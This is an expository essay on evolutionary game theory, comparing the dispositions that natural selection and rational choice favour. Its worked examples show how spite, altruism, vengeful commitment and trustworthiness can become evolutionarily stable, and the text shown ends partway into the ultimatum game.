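# When natural selection and rational choice predict different dispositions

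## Two explanations of a disposition: reasoning and selection

A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, for example to run from danger, to hit back when hit, or to share food with strangers. Natural selection and rational choice can each produce one. Gazelles run from lions because gazelles that ran left more offspring than those that stayed, and the offspring inherited the tendency. A traveller with no instinct about lions may also run, having reasoned that being eaten would prevent them from carrying out any other plan. Someone who saw only the running could not tell which process explained it.

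Much of the time this does not matter, so biologists often explain an evolved trait as if the organism had reasoned its way to it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of female rats that kill their malformed offspring. The stock explanation is that the mothers know these young will not survive and do not want to waste resources on them. This works as a shortcut even if rats make no such calculation, because a mother who did make it, and who cared only about leaving descendants, would do what the rats do. Biologists can even explain organisms that have no thoughts this way. Wilson, in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's 2018 book of the same name, mentions the cactus, whose spines biologists can describe as its strategy against browsing animals.

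Natural selection and rational choice sometimes predict different dispositions. Selection can spread spite, vengefulness or an odd sort of caution even when the individual acts they lead to leave the creature worse off. A reasoner who cared only about its own results would then behave differently from an evolved creature in the same situation. For animals and people, this difference matters mostly for explaining where motives come from. It also matters for predictions that advanced AI will have drives such as self-preservation, because the usual argument for those drives assumes that the AI reasons about its goals.

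### Payoff, fitness and utility

Much of the confusion in this area comes from confusing three quantities, two of which are payoff and fitness. A payoff is the material result of an interaction, such as food, money or territory, and it determines how many copies or offspring a type leaves. Fitness is the expected number of those copies or offspring. Alger (2022) points out in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* that when a trait is passed on culturally, the offspring that count are cultural rather than biological. In simple models, payoff equals fitness, and the symbol *w* stands for both.

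Utility is what an agent maximises by choosing according to its own preferences, and it may be unrelated to payoff. A parent who goes hungry so that a child can eat loses payoff but gains utility. Alger notes that economists do not take the maximising literally. A utility function is a mathematical way of describing someone who picks the option they prefer, and the theory does not require that person to calculate anything.

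Rational choice means choosing the act with the highest expected utility given one's beliefs. This definition doesn't specify what the agent values, so any comparison with selection needs a benchmark. The usual one is the payoff maximiser, an agent whose utility equals its own payoff.

Rational choice and natural selection also lead to different kinds of equilibrium. Rational agents are in a Nash equilibrium when none of them can increase their own utility by changing only their own choice. A population's strategy is evolutionarily stable when, once common, it has higher fitness than any rare alternative, whether or not the population's members have preferences.

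### The stability test

Alger states the test for a very large population whose members meet in random pairs. The fitness of someone who plays x against a partner who plays y is *w*(x, y). Nearly everyone plays the resident strategy x, and a small share ε plays a mutant strategy y. Both residents and mutants meet a resident with probability 1 − ε and a mutant with probability ε. Average fitness is (1 − ε) · *w*(x, x) + ε · *w*(x, y) for a resident and (1 − ε) · *w*(y, x) + ε · *w*(y, y) for a mutant. The resident strategy withstands the mutant strategy if residents have the higher average fitness.

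When ε is tiny, the terms multiplied by 1 − ε swamp the others, which leaves a simple test:

- If *w*(x, x) is greater than *w*(y, x), x resists y. Residents do better against residents than the mutant does.
- If the two are equal, x resists y only if *w*(x, y) is greater than *w*(y, y). The rare meetings with mutants break the tie.
- If *w*(x, x) is smaller than *w*(y, x), the mutant spreads.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it passes against every possible y.

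One of Alger's two running examples is the Stag Hunt. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which they can only catch together, and hunting a hare, which either can catch alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 3 to each hunter and a hare is worth 1. The entries below are the payoffs to the hunter whose choice is on the left.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 3 | 0 |
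| Hunt hare | 1 | 1 |

In a population of stag hunters, a resident earns 3 against another resident and a mutant hare hunter earns 1, so stag hunting is stable. Hare hunting is also stable, since a lone stag hunter among hare hunters earns 0 while they earn 1. How rare the newcomers must be depends on the payoffs. Here, stag hunters in a mixed population earn on average 3 times their share of the population, so they earn more than hare hunters until hare hunters make up two thirds of it.

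The tie-breaking clause matters for a strategy that mixes hunting stag and hunting hare. Suppose everyone hunts stag one time in three. Hunting stag then yields 3 × 1/3 = 1 on average, the same as hunting hare, so nobody can gain by doing anything else, and the population is in a Nash equilibrium. But it is not evolutionarily stable. If a few mutants who always hunt stag appear, the residents earn 5/3 against them and the mutants earn 3 against one another, so the mutants spread. When both players are payoff maximisers, every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria, like this one, are not evolutionarily stable.

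A stable population can be read as if its members were rational. If disposition x is stable, no alternative y does better against x than x itself does; otherwise y would have spread. So each member already maximises its own fitness, given what everyone else does, and the population behaves exactly as calculating payoff maximisers would at the same equilibrium.

The condition "given what everyone else does" is important in that reading. Selection by itself does not move the hare hunters from a payoff of 1 each to the 3 they could all get by hunting stag, because the first few stag hunters would starve. Payoff maximisers who expect one another to hunt hare get stuck at 1 for the same reason. The as-if reading therefore does not justify saying that selection maximises the fitness of a population. By Wilson's account, Okasha's book goes further and concludes that no theoretical argument justifies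 the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness, and that biologists who assume organisms are well adapted have to defend the assumption empirically.

### Sober's heuristic, and where it fails

The philosopher Elliott Sober called the shortcut the heuristic of personification. *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) states it as the claim that natural selection will favour a trait if and only if a rational individual trying to maximise its fitness would choose that trait over the alternatives. The "if and only if" makes this a strong claim, because it fails if a trait evolves that the individual would reject, or if the individual would choose a trait that never evolves.

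Sober's essay *Three differences between deliberation and evolution* (1998; abstract on PhilArchive) explores three contexts in which he thought the heuristic gives the wrong answer, all from the debate over altruism and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player can give up something to give the partner a larger benefit. Suppose altruists give up 1 to give their partner 3, and selfish players give nothing. Two altruists get 2 each, two selfish players get 0 each, and when an altruist meets a selfish player, the altruist gets −1 and the selfish player 3. Whatever the partner does, a player gets 1 more by being selfish, so a reasoner who follows the dominance principle (if one act is better in every case, choose it) will be selfish.

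Selection can favour altruism even when a rational agent would act selfishly. The agent compares the payoffs of its possible acts while holding the partner's behaviour fixed. A type spreads if its bearers do better on average than those of other types, and that average depends on whom they meet. In the extreme case where altruists meet only altruists and selfish types meet only selfish types, altruists average 2 and selfish types average 0. Altruism then takes over the population, although the dominance argument is still valid.

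Sober reasonably made his conclusion conditional on the dominance principle being correct, since not everyone accepts it. Some versions of decision theory let an agent treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar partner will choose. If like always meets like, such an agent cooperates because its own altruism would be evidence that its partner is altruistic too. On these theories, the heuristic holds in this case. The dispute is therefore partly about evolution and partly about what rationality requires, which biology can't settle.

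The repeated version of the game, which Sober also discusses, shows another difference between reasoning and selection. Suppose the same two players meet for exactly ten rounds. A reasoner who knows this can argue backwards that there is no reason to be generous in round ten, hence none in round nine, and so on to the start. Two such reasoners earn nothing. In a population that plays tit-for-tat, each player is generous in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, so members earn 20 against one another. A mutant that is always selfish earns 3 in the first round and 0 afterwards, so tit-for-tat passes the stability test against it. A mutant that plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and turns selfish in the tenth earns 21 and would spread, but only once it had appeared. Selection works only on the variants that the population happens to contain, whereas a reasoner can consider every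 strategy it can think of.

What biologists call frequency dependence underlies these cases. How fit a trait is, and whether it is fitter than the alternatives, depends on the make-up of the population. A deliberating player also has to consider what others will do, and the two kinds of dependence are similar enough to be easily confused.

An obvious repair is to change what the imagined reasoner wants. Okasha and Martens confirm that the heuristic fails for the Prisoner's Dilemma if the reasoner cares only about its own payoff. It works if costs and benefits are additive and the reasoner also gives weight to the partner's payoff, in proportion to how strongly individuals tend to be paired with their own type. They find that matters are more complex when costs and benefits are not additive. Paternotte (2020) uses Okasha and Martens's method to argue that there is unlikely to be a general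 function that evolved individuals maximise.

### Okasha's question

In his book, Okasha asks whether adaptiveness and rationality ever diverge, so that selection favours behaviour that is in some sense irrational. Wilson lists six phenomena that the book examines as possible cases: cooperation, fairness, trust, intransitive choice (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), risky choice, and choice between sooner and later rewards. Okasha replies to each argument for a divergence. According to Jonathan Birch's review, *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, the general strategy is to show that many examples of supposedly irrational evolved behaviour no longer count as irrational once one picks a suitable utility function, describes the options more carefully, or refines the norm that the behaviour seemed to break. For example, an animal that helps its sister at its own expense looks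 irrational only if one assumes that it cares only about itself.

This is a reasonable defence of evolved creatures against the charge of irrationality, but it makes the claim that they are rational less informative. An observer with enough freedom to adjust the utility function can make nearly any consistent behaviour count as rational, so the claim rules out very little. An agent with a taste for revenge is perfectly rational on this account, yet dealing with it is very different from dealing with a payoff maximiser, which would not retaliate.

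"Parting ways" can therefore mean two things. In the weaker sense, an evolved agent differs from a payoff maximiser but still maximises some utility function. In the stronger sense, it has preferences that no utility function reproduces within standard rational choice theory. Most of the literature on the evolution of preferences concerns the weaker sense, but Okasha thinks the stronger kind can also occur. According to Birch, the book locates it in choices under risk, particularly in the difference between bad luck that strikes individuals separately and bad luck that strikes everyone with the same trait at once.

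### Letting preferences evolve

The comparison so far has been between creatures that inherit their behaviour and creatures that reason, but people, at least, seem to do some of both. They inherit or absorb certain wants, then reason about how to satisfy them. In Alger's terms, preferences are the proximate driver of what someone does, and natural selection is the ultimate driver because it explains why those preferences exist.

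Economists have a family of models for this, the indirect evolutionary approach. Alger traces the work on preference evolution to Robert Frank and to Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari. The guiding question, as Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, pose it, is which preferences will prevail in a society of rational individuals if the resulting payoffs drive the evolution of preferences. The procedure has two steps:

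1. Individuals with inherited preferences meet and play a game. Each chooses rationally by its own utility function, and the pair ends up at a Nash equilibrium of the game as they see it.
2. The modeller takes the acts they chose, looks up the payoffs, and averages them for each type of preference. Types with higher average payoffs grow. The stability test then applies as before, with preferences in the place of strategies.

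Utility alone explains the first step and plays no role in the second. Güth and Kliemt (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach*, stress that evolutionary success does not motivate the choices but depends on them, and in turn shapes the preferences behind them.

The Stag Hunt shows how the procedure can select against payoff maximisers. A population of payoff maximisers has settled on hunting hares, for a payoff of 1 each. A few enthusiasts then join, who enjoy hunting stag so much that it is worth an extra 2 in utility to them whether or not they catch anything. An enthusiast hunts stag whatever its partner does, since even a failed hunt gives it a utility of 2, against 1 for a hare. Suppose that partners can see this. A payoff maximiser who meets an enthusiast then does best by hunting stag too, and both get a payoff of 3. The enthusiasts therefore earn 3 against everybody, while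 the payoff maximisers still earn only 1 against one another, so the enthusiasts spread. The extra 2 in utility adds nothing directly to the enthusiasts' payoffs and matters only because of what it leads other hunters to do.

If partners cannot tell an enthusiast from anyone else, the result reverses. The payoff maximisers keep hunting hares, the rare enthusiast catches nothing almost every time, and its type dies out. The enthusiasts would also have had no advantage if the original population had already settled on hunting stags. Results in this field often depend on such details, above all on observability, the degree to which agents can tell one another's preferences before they act.

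Selection could plausibly produce creatures with preferences, rather than a fixed response to each situation, because preferences require less complexity. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that a separate rule for every new kind of interaction may add so much complexity that selection favours agents which consistently optimise one utility function across all of them. That utility function may well give weight to what happens to others.

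The match between a stable population and a population of payoff maximisers depended on the set-up: a very large population, random meetings, partners who do not respond to an agent's type, and fitness that one can safely average. There are four main ways for it to break down:

- A disposition changes how others act, as the taste for stag hunting did.
- Like meets like, so that a type's own behaviour comes back to it.
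- Success is relative, and in a small population a rival's loss can be as good as a gain.
- Luck is shared, and one bad year can hit every bearer of a trait together.

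## Spite over a shared resource

The stag enthusiasts did well because other hunters could see their taste and changed their behaviour in response, which happened to benefit everyone. The same mechanism can reward spite, the willingness to lower one's own payoff to lower another's. Alger shows this with two people who fish in the same lake.

Each of them chooses how much effort to put in. If one chooses x and the other chooses y, the payoff to the one who chose x is

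*w*(x, y) = (10 − y/2)x − x²

The return on a unit of effort starts at 10 and falls by half a unit for every unit the other person puts in, since the other's catch leaves fewer fish. A person's own effort also reduces their payoff by x². A payoff maximiser fishes until a little more effort would no longer raise their payoff, which happens when 10 − y/2 = 2x, or x = 5 − y/4. When both people follow this rule, they fish 4 each and get 16 each. They are already overfishing, because they would get 16.67 each if both held back to 10/3, but then either could gain by fishing more.

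### How spite gets in

Suppose a newcomer arrives whose utility is its own payoff minus half of its opponent's, and each can see what the other wants. The newcomer likes hurting its opponent, and fishing harder does that, so its rule is x = 5 − y/8, and it fishes more than a payoff maximiser would against the same opponent. When both follow their rules, the newcomer fishes 140/31 (about 4.52) and its opponent cuts back to 120/31 (about 3.87). The newcomer's payoff is 16.02 and the opponent's is 14.98.

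While newcomers are rare, payoff maximisers nearly always meet one another and get 16. The newcomer gets slightly more than that, so spite spreads.

The newcomer's advantage comes entirely from its opponent fishing less in response. Suppose the newcomer fishes 4 + d. If the opponent stayed at 4, the newcomer would lose d² by overfishing. But the opponent cuts its effort by d/4, from which the newcomer gains d/2 + d²/8. When d is 0.1, the newcomer loses 0.01 and gains about 0.05. When d is 0.52, as it is here, it loses 0.27 and gains 0.29, so it is close to the point where the loss would exceed the gain.

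A payoff maximiser can't get the same result by announcing that it will fish 4.52. If the opponent believed the announcement and cut back to 3.87, the payoff maximiser would do best by fishing only 4.03. The opponent can see this, so it has no reason to cut back. The spiteful newcomer actually wants to fish 4.52, so its opponent has to plan for that.

This can happen even if the opponent doesn't know the newcomer's preferences, as long as it can observe the newcomer's effort. Alger points out that biologists have studied nearly the same equations as rules for responding to a partner's last move. Suppose the two fish every day and each responds to what the other did the day before. The newcomer answers an effort of 4 with 4.5, the opponent answers 4.5 with 3.875, and the newcomer answers that with 4.52. They have almost reached the equilibrium after three moves. If the opponent can learn neither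 the newcomer's preferences nor its effort, it has no reason to reduce its own effort, and the newcomer's advantage disappears.

### How much spite is stable

Newcomers this spiteful would stop spreading at about 13% of the population, where payoff maximisers do equally well. When two newcomers meet, they fish 4.44 each and get 14.81 each, while a payoff maximiser who meets a newcomer gets 14.98. Milder spite can spread further, and there is a simple way to find the level that nothing else can displace.

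Let k be how much one agent's effort changes the other's return to effort, so that an agent's payoff is (10 + ky)x − x². In the lake, k is −1/2. Let α be the weight an agent puts on the other's payoff. It is positive for an altruist, negative for a spiteful agent and zero for a payoff maximiser.

1. An agent with weight α chooses x so that 10 + ky − 2x + αky = 0. Rearranged, x = 5 + k(1 + α)y/2. Each extra unit of effort by its partner therefore changes its own effort by s = k(1 + α)/2.
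2. Take a newcomer in a population where everyone has weight α. If it raises its effort slightly, its payoff changes directly at the rate 10 + ky − 2x. Its partner also responds at the rate s, which adds skx. The most successful newcomer is the one whose effort makes these sum to zero: 10 + ky − 2x + skx = 0.
3. The residents are safe if they already behave like that newcomer. Among themselves x = y, so their own condition is 10 + kx − 2x + αkx = 0. This matches the newcomer's condition only if α = s.
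4. Setting α = k(1 + α)/2 and solving gives α = k/(2 − k).

The stable weight on the other person's payoff equals the partner's reaction to one more unit of effort. In the lake example, both are −0.2. Each person subtracts a fifth of the other's payoff from their own, and each would fish a fifth of a unit less if the other fished one unit more.

Everyone then fishes 25/6 (about 4.17) and gets a payoff of 15.625, so selection has left them all worse off than the payoff maximisers were. The table gives the payoff to the type on the left.

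| | Meets a payoff maximiser | Meets a mildly spiteful agent (−0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximiser | 16 | 15.58 |
| Mildly spiteful agent | 16.07 | 15.625 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between preferences instead of acts. Mild spite brings a higher payoff whichever type the partner is, so it takes over. A payoff maximiser who arrived later would get only 15.58.

### Why teamwork produces altruism instead

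If k is positive instead of negative, the stable disposition is altruistic instead of spiteful. Suppose k is +1/2, so that each person's effort makes the other's more productive, as when two people build a boat together. Payoff maximisers each put in 6.67 and get 44.44. The stable weight is 0.5/1.5, or +1/3. People with that weight each put in 7.5 and get 46.875.

When a rare altruist with this weight works with a payoff maximiser, the altruist puts in 7.27 and the partner responds by putting in 6.82 instead of 6.67. The altruist gets 44.63 and the partner gets 46.49. Selection favours the altruist even though its partner does better, because the average payoff maximiser works with another payoff maximiser and gets only 44.44.

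| | Shared lake (k = −1/2) | Teamwork (k = +1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort and payoff of payoff maximisers | 4 and 16 | 6.67 and 44.44 |
| Stable weight on the other's payoff | −0.2 | +0.33 |
| Effort and payoff at the stable weight | 4.17 and 15.625 | 7.5 and 46.875 |
| Best effort both could agree on, and its payoff | 3.33 and 16.67 | 10 and 50 |

Economists call efforts strategic substitutes when more effort by one side lowers the other's return to extra effort, as in the lake. A payoff maximiser then responds to a harder-working partner by doing less. Efforts are strategic complements when more effort by one side raises the other's return to extra effort, and a payoff maximiser then responds by doing more. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that whether altruism evolves depends on whether efforts are substitutes or complements. According to Alger, the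 general pattern for agents who put some weight on a partner's payoff and can see one another's preferences is that stability requires spite under substitutes and altruism under complements.

This distinction is different from whether effort helps or harms the other side, though the two are easy to confuse. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* summarises the same findings as altruism where actions help others and spite where they harm them. That is accurate for this game, because k controls both properties, but in other games efforts can be substitutes even when they help. Suppose two neighbours maintain a shared ditch. Each benefits from the other's digging, but the more one digs, the less there is left worth doing. A neighbour who is visibly a little spiteful digs less, and benefits because the other makes up for some of it.

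Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, apply this to human prehistory. Hunting big game usually takes teamwork, while people gathering scarce food get in one another's way, so selection could sustain more altruism among big-game hunters. This is a prediction from the model, and I would not read it as a finding about actual hunters. The stable weight also depends on how closely related the people who work together are, which differs between real societies.

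### Nearly every smooth game has this property

The lake could be a special case that someone picked because it works. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that it isn't. They considered agents who maximise their payoff plus some bias, which might be altruism, spite, concern for status or something else, and which can be strong, weak, positive, negative or zero. For almost every combination of a game and a type of bias, some nonzero amount of the bias gives its owner a higher payoff against an unbiased opponent. The population therefore never converges on payoff maximisers. Their proof relies on several conditions:

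- Players choose from a continuous range of actions, and payoffs and biases change smoothly with those actions.
- The equilibrium is in pure strategies (nobody randomises), and nobody is at the limit of what they can do.
- Players see each other's preferences perfectly.
- Every degree of the bias is present at the start, and types with higher average payoffs grow at the expense of the others.

The reason is the same one that produces the d² term in the lake example. A payoff maximiser chooses the action at the top of a smooth payoff curve, where the curve is flat, so a small step away barely lowers its payoff. The opponent's response to that step usually has a much larger effect, which benefits the agent if the step is in the right direction. So a small amount of either the bias or its opposite raises the agent's payoff.

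The word "almost" is necessary, although Alger's summary of the theorem omits it. If k is zero, neither person's effort affects the other, so there is no response to exploit and payoff maximisers are safe. Such cases are rare in roughly the sense that a number picked at random from a continuous range is almost never exactly zero.

The restriction to continuous actions matters more. In the Stag Hunt, players have only two actions. A hunter among hare hunters who got an extra 0.1 in utility from hunting stag would still hunt hares, so the small bias would change nobody's behaviour. The enthusiasts needed a bias of more than 1 to change theirs. Heifetz and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover games like this, which require comparing large changes in preferences instead of tiny ones.

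The theorem also leaves open where a population ends up, ruling out only a population of payoff maximisers. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), a companion paper by the same three economists, gives conditions under which the population settles on a single degree of bias from any starting mix that includes every degree. The main conditions are that each pair of types has exactly one equilibrium, and that repeatedly discarding the types that always do worse than some other type leaves only one type.

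### It depends on which preferences the modeller allows

The preferences a modeller allows can determine which ones turn out to be stable. Bester and Güth allowed weights on the other player's payoff from 0 to 1. With substitutes, the best available weight was therefore 0, and they concluded that self-interest was stable. *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (Bolle, 2000), a comment on their paper, and *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* (Possajennikov) kept the same game but also allowed negative weights, and payoff maximisers lost to spiteful agents.

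Heifetz and colleagues analyse this same game with agents who misjudge the return on their own effort instead of being spiteful. Overconfidence is stable whether efforts are substitutes or complements. With the lake's numbers, the stable agent believes its return starts at 10.53 instead of 10, and everyone fishes 4.21 and gets 15.51. In the teamwork version, the stable agent believes its return starts at 10.91, and everyone puts in 7.27 and gets 46.28.

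So overconfidence raises effort in both the lake and the team, much as spite does in the lake and altruism does in the team. But an overconfident fisher has nothing against the other person. A spiteful fisher might pay to have the other's boat sunk even if they never fished in the same lake again, and an overconfident one wouldn't. I think this seriously limits what we can learn about motives from the models, which are much better at predicting that visible agents will fish too hard than at predicting why.

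A wider choice of preferences can reverse the conclusion that everyone ends up worse off. Suppose a few copiers, who want only to match their partner's effort, enter the mildly spiteful population. Against a resident, a copier fishes 25/6 and gets 15.625, the same as residents get from one another. Two copiers are content with any effort they share, and if they settle on 10/3, they get 16.67 each. Copiers therefore do as well as residents in most meetings and better in the rare meetings with each other, so they spread.

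Alger and Weibull report a general version of this result, due to Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, for games with a finite number of actions. If any preferences can appear and everyone can see them, a population can be stable only if its members get the highest payoff they could all get by playing the same strategy. Otherwise, newcomers could earn more by treating residents as the residents treat one another while cooperating among themselves. This predicts a much better outcome than the lake example, but it requires newcomers with exactly the right preferences to appear and to find the good equilibrium when they meet.

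A narrow range of possible preferences can lead to a worse outcome. Alger and Weibull also describe a result of Banerjee and Weibull about Hawk-Dove, a game in which two players can fight over a resource or give way. Two fighters get −1 each, two who give way get 2 each, and a fighter gets 4 from someone who gives way and gets 0. Payoff maximisers fight two thirds of the time against one another and average 0.67. If some agents are bullies, who always fight, and everyone can recognise them, payoff maximisers give way to them. When the only possible types are bullies, payoff maximisers and agents who always give way, the population settles at ten bullies for every three payoff maximisers, and both types average 0.15.

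All of these models match agents at random. A fisher who could choose partners would leave one who lowers their payoff by a whole unit, so spite might be harder to sustain. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) lets preferences determine whom agents pair up with as well as how they behave, and finds that neither selfish preferences nor preferences for efficient outcomes always prevail.

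### Reasoning can pick the same distortion

Business owners can arrive at the same distorted preferences by reasoning, without any selection. Alger and Weibull compare the evolutionary models with a model by Fershtman and Judd in which the owners of two competing firms each decide how to pay a manager. Suppose the price is 12 minus the firms' combined output, and each unit costs 2 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 3.33 units and earns 11.11. An owner who publicly pays the manager for sales revenue alone gets a manager who produces more. The rival's manager sees the contract and cuts back, and the first owner's profit rises to 12.44. But the other owner can do the same. In equilibrium both managers ignore costs, and each firm produces 4 units and earns 8.

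Both owners care only about profit, and each has worked out that a manager with a different goal will make more of it, given what the other owner does. A payoff maximiser who could publicly choose its own preferences would have the same reason to become a little spiteful before going to the lake, but once it is there with its preferences visible, it is too late to do so.

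## Revenge and trustworthiness as commitments

Unlike a spiteful fisher, who has to overfish every day to benefit from being spiteful, a vengeful person may benefit without ever taking revenge, because people who know about their temper avoid provoking them. The temper works as a commitment because it binds the person in advance to revenge that a payoff maximiser would not choose when the moment came.

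### A deterrence game

An owner has goods worth 10, and a raider can take goods worth 4. If the owner hits back after a raid, the owner loses another 3 and the raider loses 6.

| | Owner's payoff | Raider's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No raid | 10 | 0 |
| Raid, owner does nothing | 6 | 4 |
| Raid, owner hits back | 3 | −2 |

Suppose a raider has just taken 4 of an owner's 10. The owner can keep the remaining 6 by doing nothing, or end up with 3 by hitting back. A payoff maximiser does nothing, so a raider who foresees this will raid. An avenger is an owner who gets more utility from hitting back than the 3 it loses by doing so. A raider who recognises an avenger expects to end up with −2 and stays away, so the avenger keeps all 10. Even a single avenger among payoff maximisers earns 10 while they earn 6, so its type spreads.

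Raiders sometimes raid avengers by mistake or out of recklessness. Suppose they do so with frequency e and always raid payoff maximisers. An avenger then averages 10 − 7e, which is more than the payoff maximiser's 6 as long as e is below 4/7, or about 57%. Vengefulness can survive a lot of error because avengers lose less by taking revenge than they save by deterring raids. When e is 0.1, an avenger loses 3 by taking revenge in one encounter out of ten and saves 4 in each of the other nine. If raiders also mistakenly spare payoff maximisers with frequency e, payoff maximisers average 6 + 4e and the limit falls to 4/11, or about 36%.

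Errors limit how much vengefulness is beneficial. Suppose the owner can choose how hard to hit back, and each unit of harm he inflicts lowers his own payoff by half a unit. Harm of slightly more than 4 deters a raider and lowers the owner's payoff by slightly more than 2, so a milder avenger averages about 10 − 6e. *Equilibrium Vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2006) reports the same pattern in a game where one player decides whether to trust another and can punish a betrayal. People sometimes betray a partner by accident, for example by oversleeping. Fitness jumps at the level of vengefulness just high enough to deter betrayal, then declines as vengefulness increases, because angrier people lose more by punishing accidental betrayals.

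Revenge also has to depend on what the raider did. If an owner hit every passing stranger, a stranger would get −6 for staying peaceful and −2 for raiding, so the stranger would raid.

### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of such threats without reference to evolution. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) argues that a bargainer can gain power by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to get it for $16,000. Refusing to pay more won't convince a seller who knows what the house is worth to the buyer. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the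 sale.

Schelling applies the same reasoning to threats that the threatener would have no incentive to carry out. The threatener still has an incentive to be bound to them, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Schelling suggests staking one's reputation on the threat, signing a contract with a third party, or handing the decision to an agent who is paid to follow through. The threatener might also pretend to want revenge badly enough to accept the damage, but Schelling remarks that this is probably easiest for people who really are vengeful.

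That remark comes close to the evolutionary theory. Real anger has an advantage over a contract because the parties can undo a contract. In the house example, the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. When a threat backed by a contract has failed, both sides would like to cancel it. An angry person doesn't want to be released, and there is no third party to pay off.

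Schelling also points out that no threat is too large as long as the other side believes it, since a successful threat never has to be carried out. This holds only if threats never fail by accident. When raiders make mistakes, owners have to carry out their threats, and any severity beyond what deterrence requires adds to their own losses.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer named the emotional version of the idea in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, credit him with suggesting that people's preferences depend on what others have just done. A spiteful fisher puts the same negative weight on everyone's payoff, whereas someone with such preferences might wish a partner well until the partner cheats, and then accept a loss to hurt them.

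Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, starts from blushing. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage when others decide whom to trust. Frank models which tastes would develop if they helped people commit to acts that will later look unattractive. He developed the idea in a 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*. According to the summary in Collins (2012), *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish cheats even when they lose more than they gain by doing so.

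Threats may also help to produce the anger that makes them credible. *Credible Threats* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants could send a message before playing. Threats changed what people expected, led to more costly punishment, and deterred the other players from taking advantage. The underlying theory is that anger depends on beliefs, so a message that changes beliefs can change how willing people are to punish.

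### Promises and honest people

Unlike a threat, a promise has to be carried out when it works. Del Corral (2015), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, points out that once a commitment has influenced the other person, fulfilling it no longer serves the agent's interests.

Akdeniz and van Veelen illustrate this with a small trust game. A trustor has 3 euros and can either keep them or send them all to a trustee. If the trustor sends them, they double to 6, and the trustee decides how much to return. A trustee who maximises their own payoff would return nothing, so the trustor keeps the money and the trustee gets nothing. If the trustor knows that the trustee would feel bad about returning less than 4 euros, the trustor sends the money and ends up with 4 euros, and the trustee ends up with 2. The trustee's conscience costs them 4 euros once the money has been sent, but without it the trustor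 would not have sent the money.

In the deterrence game, the owner's temper only decides who gets the disputed 4, whereas trustworthiness in the trust game increases the total from 3 to 6. Trustworthiness also helps when people can choose their partners, since a trustor would pick the trustee with a conscience. Hard bargaining is a disadvantage in that setting because others would rather deal with someone softer.

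Akdeniz and van Veelen describe an experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson that allowed both threats and promises. The first player could invest 60 kronor to produce 100, the second player proposed how to split it, and the first could accept or reject. When first players could threaten to reject low offers, they got better offers, and more of them invested. When second players could make promises instead, even more first players invested, and the second players kept their word.

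Commitment can also explain why people care whether a friend is sincere. Suppose two friends each have an independent 50% chance of being lucky. A lucky one gets 3 and an unlucky one gets 0, but if only one is lucky, sharing gives both of them 2. Friends who always share average 1.75 each, while friends who never share average 1.5. But the lucky one loses 1 by sharing, so a friend who only calculates their own gain would refuse to share when the other is unlucky.

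Frank explains that dishonest people survive, despite the advantages of honesty, because people can recognise honesty only at a cost. In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank notes that honest people do much better with one another than cheats do with other cheats. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, giving costs 1 and brings the partner 3, so if honest people give and cheats don't, two honest partners get 2 each and two cheats get 0. Suppose an honest person can, at a cost of 0.5, check people carefully enough to be sure of finding an honest partner.

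1. Checking gives an honest person 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.
2. If a share h of the population is honest, taking a partner at random gives 2h − (1 − h) = 3h − 1.
3. Checking is therefore worth the cost only when h is below 5/6.
4. Below 5/6, honest people check and get 1.5, while cheats have only each other to deal with and get 0. Honesty spreads.
5. Above 5/6, nobody checks. Cheats get 3h, which is 1 more than honest people get, so cheating spreads.

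The population therefore stays near five honest people for every cheat. If checking cost only 0.1, about 97% would be honest. David Friedman applies the same logic to hiring in *The Rational Bully*. If all workers were honest, employers would have no reason to check, and a moderately good liar could collect both the higher wage of an honest worker and the profits of dishonesty.

In Friedman and Singh's model, a similar mixture of vengeful and non-vengeful people can survive when players sometimes misread one another, and both types gain from trusting each other. But the model has a second stable outcome in which only the non-vengeful survive and nobody trusts anybody.

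### The ultimatum game

Güth and Yaari's 1992 bargaining model showed how a preference for retaliation could evolve. In the ultimatum game, a simple example of bargaining, a proposer offers a split of 4 euros, in whole euros, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A payoff-maximising responder accepts 1 euro, so a proposer who knows this has no reason to offer more.

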